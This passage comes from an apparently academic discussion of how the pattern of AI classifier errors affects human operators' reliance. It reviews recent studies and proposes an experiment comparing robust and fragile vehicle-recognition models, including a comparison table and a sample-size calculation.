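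Researchers have recently started paying more attention to related questions. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still finds little earlier research that compares patterns of AI errors. For language models, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) studies errors on tasks of varying difficulty, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines explanations, sources and inconsistencies.

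In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus et al. test classifiers at three levels of accuracy, each with and without a display of the AI's confidence. This lets them separate the effect of fewer errors from the effect of a warning. The design would supply part of the missing evidence, but it would also need to compare models that make the same number of errors on different inputs.

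Suitable models are easy to find. The two ResNet-50 networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared had almost the same clean error but differed by 20 points on simulated blur. A team could train several vehicle models each way and give them to operators in three comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays equal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and fragile models on a realistic mix of clear and hazy photographs | Clean accuracy | Everything that follows from robustness |
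| The same models on photographs chosen so that both make equally many errors | Clean accuracy and number of errors | Where the errors occur |
| One model with and without a confidence display | The model's answers | The warning |

As in any comparison of designs, the team should use several models of each kind. The operators should learn the right answers only as often as they would at work. Each operator should also judge some photographs without the model, so that the team can compare the operator and model together with whichever of them does better alone.

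Each operator should work with only one kind of model, since habits from the first could affect how she uses the second. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.23, the average in the meta-analysis, that is almost 300 per group. With 25 per group, as in the assembly-line game, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8. He and colleagues had about 58 people in each of their four groups, enough for about 0.5. Trained operators are scarce, so a programme may have to begin with online participants and confirm only the largest effects with operators.

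If the operators do better with the robust models on the realistic mix, but equally well with either kind of model when the number of errors is the same, the benefit comes from fewer errors. A parameter sweep would then be enough to choose between such models. If a difference remains when the number of errors is equal, where the errors occur also matters, and the team should test the leading candidates with operators before choosing one.
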